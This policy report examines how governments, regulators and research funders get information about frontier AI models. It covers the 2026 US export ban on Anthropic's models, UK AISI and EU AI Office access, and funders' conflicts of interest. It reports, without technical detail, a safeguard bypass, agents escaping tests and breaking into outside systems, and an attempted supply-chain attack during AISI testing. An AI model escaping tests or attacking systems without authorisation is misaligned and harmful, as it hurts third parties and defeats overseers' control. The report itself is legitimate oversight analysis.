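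Two days later, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Accounts differ on how Jassy came to tell them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, were told that he raised it during a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called.

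On Friday 12 June officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Someone close to the company said it got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat, while a senior official said the administration had spent hours begging. That evening the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working at Anthropic, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

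The executive order, issued ten days earlier, stated that its testing section did not authorise compulsory licensing. Commerce used a different power, probably a 2018 export law that lets it privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It published neither the directive nor its reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written these powers for models that people use over the internet. Even so, companies now know that the government can block a release, although its testing is voluntary. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

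Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was already on sale. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

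Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report and had run the comparison itself. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, denied that the bypass was simple or trivial. Officials may also have reasoned that if one method got past the safeguards in two days, others would follow. Without Amazon's report or the NSA's assessment, outsiders can't determine whether the government overreacted.

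CAISI seems to have tested the model itself days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. CAISI was under orders not to publish, so its view of the safeguards is public only because Anthropic described it. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had considered too weak to leave in place.

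CAISI and Amazon could both have been right, because a safeguard can resist nearly every attack and still have a weakness. A government with good testers would normally ask them how serious the weakness was before acting. Here, officials took the matter to the NSA and decided within about a day. They had first relied on Anthropic for assurance that Fable was safe, then on another company for evidence that it wasn't.

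The bypass may not have been the main reason for the ban. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. If the main concern was who had access to Mythos, no test of Fable's safeguards would have resolved it.

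Technical evidence seems to have mattered more in ending the ban. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and the company trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let what his letter called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the controls entirely four days later.

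Lutnick cited an evaluation by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been pressing Commerce to reach a deal, so it is hard to tell how much the decision depended on the tests and how much on politics. According to Transformer, CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

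### A chemistry test from a commercial supplier

Public testers also depend on companies for some of their tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells testing services to companies and governments, released a benchmark called DualChem. It was the first to come from a research agreement with CAISSI that Scale announced in February 2025. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built the test, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

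DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, where the same knowledge could be used to make drugs or poisons. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Scale also compared the models' judgments of risk with those of experts and found that they varied widely. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when they judged the risk high and the benefit low.

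Buying a test from a specialist is sensible for a small agency, and Scale keeps the questions private. But the supplier decides, among other things, which questions to include and what counts as a correct answer, and CAISI needs enough chemists of its own to check those decisions. Scale also has customers and investors in the AI industry. Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the decisions. He also said Scale could easily build more such tests in other fields, which would bring the company more business.

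### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information from a lab without its agreement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

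The FTC can subpoena records that CAISSI could only ask for and that METR saw at OpenAI on terms the company had agreed to. If a company refuses, the FTC can go to court. But its questions must be part of an investigation into unfair or deceptive practices, so they mostly concern what companies have already done and what they told customers about it. Subpoenas are poorly suited to finding out what upcoming models can do. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so people who worry about political influence over CAISSI have some reason to worry about the FTC too.

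The law generally requires the FTC to keep material it collects this way confidential. If the FTC sues, some of the evidence will probably come out in court. If it settles or drops the case, Congress and the public may never see much of what its staff learned about safety incidents at both labs.

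## How Britain and the European Union get access to models

The FTC can subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic because they are American companies. Britain and the EU want the same kind of information from companies that answer to another government. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American owner. Britain has skilled testers, but they depend on labs to give them access voluntarily. EU law compels labs to cooperate, but the EU has few people who can test the models.

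### Why labs let AISI in

No British law requires a lab to give AISI access to a model. Labs provide access under voluntary agreements, and in return they learn about their models' flaws. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's staff send their results to the company, which tries to fix the problems and reports back. By May 2026 the staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

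The labs describe some of these flaws in their own documents, such as the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable. That is good evidence that the flaws were real, since a lab has no reason to publish false reports of flaws in its own product. But the lab decides which flaws to include, so readers can't tell how many AISI reported.

AISI has sometimes had access to more than finished models. According to its blog, it tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, and in 2026 it attacked the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents. The 2026 work gave it some evidence about internal deployment, which outsiders rarely get.

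Because several labs cooperate, AISI can also compare rivals' models before release. This proved useful after an accident during one of AISI's routine hacking tests, when agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. On 28 September 2026 AISI published a new evaluation of this behaviour, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

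The accident also exposed a weakness in AISI's security. AISI disclosed the incident itself and described improvements on 1 October, but said some work remained. A lab that worries about its models escaping could reasonably cite this as a reason to give outsiders less access.

### What the Trends Report measured

Most work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) reaches the public one model at a time. The main exception is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report appeared on 18 December 2025 and draws on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI tested mainly general-purpose language models, plus some open ones to see how abilities spread. It combined the results to show trends, so the report is more useful for following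 the whole field than for judging one company's product.

AISI measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could finish without human help. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for some tasks. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that in 2025 a model completed, for the first time, an expert-level task that calls for up to ten years of experience.

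In biology and chemistry, models did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. They also helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't otherwise have done. The second result should worry officials more, because making a weapon takes practical work as well as knowledge.

The December figure for hacking was soon out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which would make tasks nearly six times longer each year. An official still using the December figure would have expected less than half that growth. AISI could correct the estimate quickly because labs kept giving it new models, but one lab stopped doing so in September.

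### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so it had not lost all pre-release access.

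AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, writing that according to Anthropic "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The committee also had trouble getting information from AISI. Its chair complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs were away.

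De Zoete's letter did not explain Anthropic's decision. The company had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but they spoke anonymously and had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

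On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said this had "been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, AISI's early test of Astra either followed an American review or was an exception. The official also said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies.

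On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit described this as the US reversing its policy. Narayan said only that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access". The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The testing of Gemini is also weak evidence that the reported request had ended, because Google was not one of the two companies that had reportedly received it.

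| | Confirmed on the record | Reported without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, released 1 September | AISI did not get it, and Anthropic said that nobody outside the US had it | British officials suspected an American request |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released 22 September | Nothing about AISI's access | The White House asked both labs to wait for American tests |
| Access announced 12 October | AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon and other new models | Washington had reversed its policy |

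The confirmed facts show that AISI's access to models depends on American government policy as well as the goodwill of labs. No agreement between AISI and Anthropic could have prevented the American export ban in June. The Financial Times reported that by August the Cabinet Office was urgently assessing the risk of losing access to new models.

A British law requiring access would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could fine a lab or keep its products off the British market, but a lab given conflicting orders by the British and American governments would probably obey the American one. Narayan conceded that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

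### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission the legal powers that Britain lacks. These powers came into force on 2 August 2026. The AI Office exercises them in stages, which Christoph (2026) describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The office normally starts by demanding technical documentation, summaries of training data and other documents under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel issues an alert, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts to do this, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make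 binding.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The same cap applies to a company that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 101 of the Act sets no lower cap for such refusals, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent.

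The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, also sets rules for evaluations, covering the technical means companies must use to provide access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has to agree such terms with each lab.

These rights apply to models on the EU market, so Anthropic could argue that they don't cover Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. But the same underlying model is on general sale as Fable 5.1, so the AI Office would have a good argument for demanding access to it. Anthropic would still face conflicting orders if Washington forbade it to comply.

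### From dialogue to formal requests

Since 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Companies must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should learn about such models without waiting for an invitation to test them.

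Dialogue suits a small office because a lab's engineers can explain in an afternoon what the lab's documents leave unclear. They may also speak more freely when they aren't defending the company against a fine. But outsiders can't tell whether the office asked hard questions or accepted vague answers.

The EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information within a month of the powers taking effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies received one, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten requests concerned safety and about 20 copyright and training data, and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and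 some Chinese companies. The office also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*.

The safety questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If that is accurate, the office needed its legal power to get more than the companies would volunteer.

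On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. (Bloomberg's anonymous sources date the approach to October.) Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't bring to light incidents a company has missed.

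In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected the European Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model.

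The Act's exemption for research may complicate the planned cases. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The outcome will affect how much the AI Office can find out about models that a lab is still testing or using only internally, which are the models outsiders already know least about.

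In September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it can run its own tests, it will struggle to check what companies write. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three European non-profit groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

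The American government can retaliate if the EU uses these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### The scientific panel

The EU has tried to make up for its shortage of testers by using independent experts. The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years, and most work in universities. They sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

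Besides advising, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a model if a simple majority approves. The alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request corrective measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information. A minority of the panel can therefore start an inquiry that the AI Office might have preferred to avoid.

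Members of the EU's AI scientific panel can also carry out evaluations for the AI Office. But most have other jobs, and academics seldom get to practise on unreleased frontier models. They may be more useful for deciding what to ask a company and spotting answers that make no sense than for weeks of hands-on testing. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI systems escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

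### ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos

The EU negotiated its best-known access to a frontier model. In late May Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides spent months arguing over the type and scope of access. The American export restrictions in June further complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The French site BDM reported in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

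By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not get access to it. About five months had passed since the company announced Mythos Preview. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have slightly more than doubled while ENISA waited.

The AI Office gained its power to demand access during these talks, but the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The prospect of a legal demand may have helped, though no public evidence shows that it did. ENISA's access doesn't replace an evaluation by the AI Office, because a cybersecurity agency has little reason to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

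### What each route can reveal

AISI's testers run models themselves and read the records of their own tests, so they can discover things that a model's maker has not noticed. AISI knew about Mythos 5's attack on real organisations because the agents were running on AISI's systems. Anthropic could not have described that incident in answer to an information request unless AISI had told the company about it.

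The AI Office can ask a company what it knows, including facts that no test of a model would reveal. For example, it can ask how many agents have escaped, what the company's internal tests found and what data it trained on. It can put the same questions to about ten companies, including Chinese ones and others that would never volunteer the answers. It can also order a company to fix a problem, while AISI can only report one.

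AISI can't tell whether a lab has a stronger model that it hasn't shared. The AI Office can ask, but it has few ways to check the answer, and a company that misleads it risks a fine only if someone finds out. If the two bodies could exchange information, AISI could use companies' answers to decide what to test, and the AI Office could use AISI's results to identify doubtful answers. Confidentiality terms on both sides probably prevent much of this exchange.

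So far, Britain's approach has produced much more public evidence. AISI has published dozens of results, while the Commission has not published the companies' replies. But the EU's powers last until its legislators change the law, whereas Britain could lose access again with the next model.

### Countries with neither testers nor legal powers

Most governments have neither AISI's access nor the EU's legal powers. They depend on partnerships and on what the labs, AISI and CAISI choose to publish. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. An international network of public testing bodies, which includes Japan and South Korea, also compares methods. This helps small institutes learn how to test models, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased ones.

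A government with a few capable testers can still evaluate open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A country that tests only open models therefore learns about new hacking abilities roughly half a year late, and the delay may differ for other risks.

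Open models don't help governments find out what happens inside a lab. Australia has a testing institute and a British partner, but its government still learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. A duty to report incidents promptly, like the one in the EU, would have helped Australia more than better tests, but only if OpenAI had noticed the breach.

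## How research funders learn about AI and where their money comes from

Foundations are in much the same position as Australia's government. They can't compel a lab to answer questions, and few of them employ people who test models. Much of the money they may soon be able to give away also comes from fortunes made at the labs.

### From choosing a problem to judging the results

To choose a problem, a grant-maker needs to know which risks are growing and who is already working on them. News of growing risks often comes from the labs. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues for urgency partly by noting that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI both defined that level and decided that the model had reached it. The foundation also cites a survey in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that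 an AI system as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold. A survey like this gives funders a reason to worry that doesn't come from a lab, but someone still has to test whether models have become that good.

Funders can easily be late to act on advances in AI. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that better models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was still catching up in 2025.

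Grant-makers then need applicants. Some wait for proposals, while others design a project and look for someone to run it. Both need to know who is capable and available, and they learn this from researchers, past grantees, other funders and training programmes. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies. The people who vouch for an applicant may therefore have trained or worked with lab staff.

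Checking an applicant's claims is harder. Suppose a team wants money for a new way to catch AI agents that deceive their users. The funder can judge the team's skill from its papers and references, but usually only lab staff know whether a lab has already tried the idea and dropped it. A lab researcher may also be the best judge of whether the method would work on the newest models, but may favour projects useful to the lab.

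Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers personal ties of this kind among the foundation's staff. Grant investigators must list close friends, family, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can recommend a second reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. The policy reduces favouritism, but it doesn't give the foundation access to facts that only a lab has.

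After the work is finished, a funder has to judge whether it made a difference. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and considers it a success because testers now routinely use it on models before release. Funders could learn from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview that the puzzles had since become too easy.

Most results are less public than this, and funders learn about them from their own staff and grantees' private reports. Coefficient Giving has a decade of such reports, so it knows things about its grantees that other donors don't. But grantees have a reason to describe their work favourably. A former grant-maker at the foundation also says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to take part of its record on trust.

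### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its public AI grants came to roughly $400 million in 2025. By rough public estimates, the 2026 figure is more than all the other main AI safety funders combined planned to give.

Few people decide where this money goes. A quick estimate in March 2026 put the number of full-time AI safety grant-makers in the world at 30 to 60. Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. Its staff have turned down or delayed promising proposals because they lacked time to investigate them. They also closed an open call for proposals on AI governance to spend more time starting projects themselves. Grant-makers this short of time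 probably rely more on people they already know.

Some people in the field doubt that the shortage is as bad as it looks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to assess applications, and they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. If these quick reviews work, Coefficient Giving could do more of them. Its staff reply that designing a project and finding a founder takes far more time and knowledge than assessing applications. They also say that some of the fund's choices look doubtful to people with private information about the organisations, a claim that donors without that information can't check.

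Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and that other funders "can correct our blind spots". Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff like, and it may not be a good fit for some conservative policy groups. For these reasons, the staff say they can typically offer outside donors AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones.

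At least once, another funder corrected a blind spot. When Coefficient Giving was slow to fund technical research, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, was already paying for it. But additional donors don't always judge independently. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and if they all follow its advice, they rely on the same information and repeat the same mistakes.

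Some grantees depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $47.8 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96 per cent of all the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Governments use Epoch AI's data and have paid for its advice, so a single private foundation supports a good deal of what officials know about AI trends. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on AI policy and on Coefficient Giving itself.

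### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, once tried to learn about AI from inside a lab. It recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and in return its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from anything OpenAI did with the money. It hoped to understand AI research better, get to know leading researchers and influence how OpenAI handled safety.

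Much of the advice behind the grant came from people close to OpenAI. The foundation had picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising labs to work with, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all of this and said it had also consulted other labs and safety groups. Readers could therefore take these ties into account, but they couldn't know what advisers without such ties would have recommended.

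Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly gained from the deal the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

It is hard to tell what the foundation gained from its grant to OpenAI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an online discussion, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to prove what any one board member changed. In this account, OpenAI would have existed without the grant but would probably have looked for new investors before 2019. Another commenter objected that a lab with more money can run more experiments, which raises its chance of a breakthrough. If so, the grant may have sped up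 the technology whose risks the foundation wanted to reduce.

Board membership is also an awkward way for a funder to gather information. Directors owe the organisation loyalty and often confidentiality, so Karnofsky probably couldn't share much of what he learned with colleagues who were deciding on other grants. Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, citing these duties as one reason, and suggests they act as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Amodei and his sister Daniela went on to help found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is now Daniela's husband, also works there.

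### Public research programmes with company partners

Public funders take money from labs too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The UK government announced that Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch.

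AISI chose the projects through an open competition, which depends less on personal contacts than finding a founder does. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, assessed them all and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and AISI funded 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

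No public evidence shows that a company influenced these choices. Companies could more easily affect the research questions the programme favours, which its expert advisers help to set. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists seven of these advisers. Five work at universities, and one, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. AISI also tests OpenAI's models while OpenAI pays for part of a programme that AISI runs. If OpenAI withdrew, outside researchers would lose money but AISI's testers would keep their budget. AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but by August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year.

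In the United States, companies have mainly contributed computing power and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives academics processors, models and data they could not otherwise afford. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners. FedScoop reported that at the launch in 2024, Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits and NVIDIA offered $30 million in support, mostly computing time. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

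OpenAI's condition steered academics towards subjects that many safety funders would have chosen anyway. But the credits let researchers study how OpenAI's models behave, not how the company trains them. The companies on NSF's list made their commitments for the pilot phase, and the agency is now planning a permanent operating centre. According to NSF, one of its officials called the partners' contributions "critical" and hoped they would continue. If they don't, the government will have to buy the computing itself or offer academics less of it.

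### Fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated what the pledges might be worth, using a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8 per cent of the company. That puts their combined stake at 12.6 per cent and the pledged share at about 10 per cent. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion at the time, so the pledges were worth about $38 billion. At the company's value after its first day on the stock market in November, about $1.75 trillion, the same calculation gives $176 billion.

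The second figure is too high because it is based on a larger stake than the founders own. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which draws on Fortune and the prospectus. At the offer price of $83, 80 per cent of those shares are worth $112 billion, the same figure as in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. New shares sold to investors or given to staff may have diluted the founders' stakes, or Forbes may have overestimated them.

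| Basis of the estimate | Founders' combined stake | Company's value | Value of the 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes estimate, February 2026 valuation | 12.6% | $380bn | $38bn |
| Forbes estimate, value after first day of trading | 12.6% | $1.75tn | $176bn |
| Actual shares, offer price | About 9.4% | $1.5tn | $112bn |
| Actual shares, value after first day of trading | About 9.4% | $1.75tn | $131bn |

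Even the lower figure, $112 billion, would change philanthropy. If the founders gave away 5 per cent of it each year, that would be $5.6 billion a year, more than five times what Coefficient Giving planned to spend on AI in 2026. Much of it would probably go to causes other than AI, such as global health. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money. They jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special class of share, and they could keep that control after giving away most of their stock.

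Anthropic is also putting 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it will own outright. Unlike a foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does and to keep its shares out of lobbying and political giving. About half of the company's employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Together with the founders' pledges, these plans cover roughly a fifth of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

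The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has already received 26 per cent of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, and the foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that the foundation has hired Coefficient Giving's former head of science and health grants. OpenAI says the foundation will also pay for independent testing of AI models and for safety standards. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads that work.

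If an evaluator with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation published a finding that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion on paper, 13 times the minimum it planned to spend in 2026. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of non-profits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

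Donors who sell their shares before making grants no longer have this financial interest, although they may still feel loyal to the company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

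### Which donations evaluators accept

The groups that study labs have very different rules about this money. The table gives METR's and Epoch AI's rules as they describe them, and the other groups' rules as Transformer reported them in March 2026.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Donations from lab employees | Other ties |
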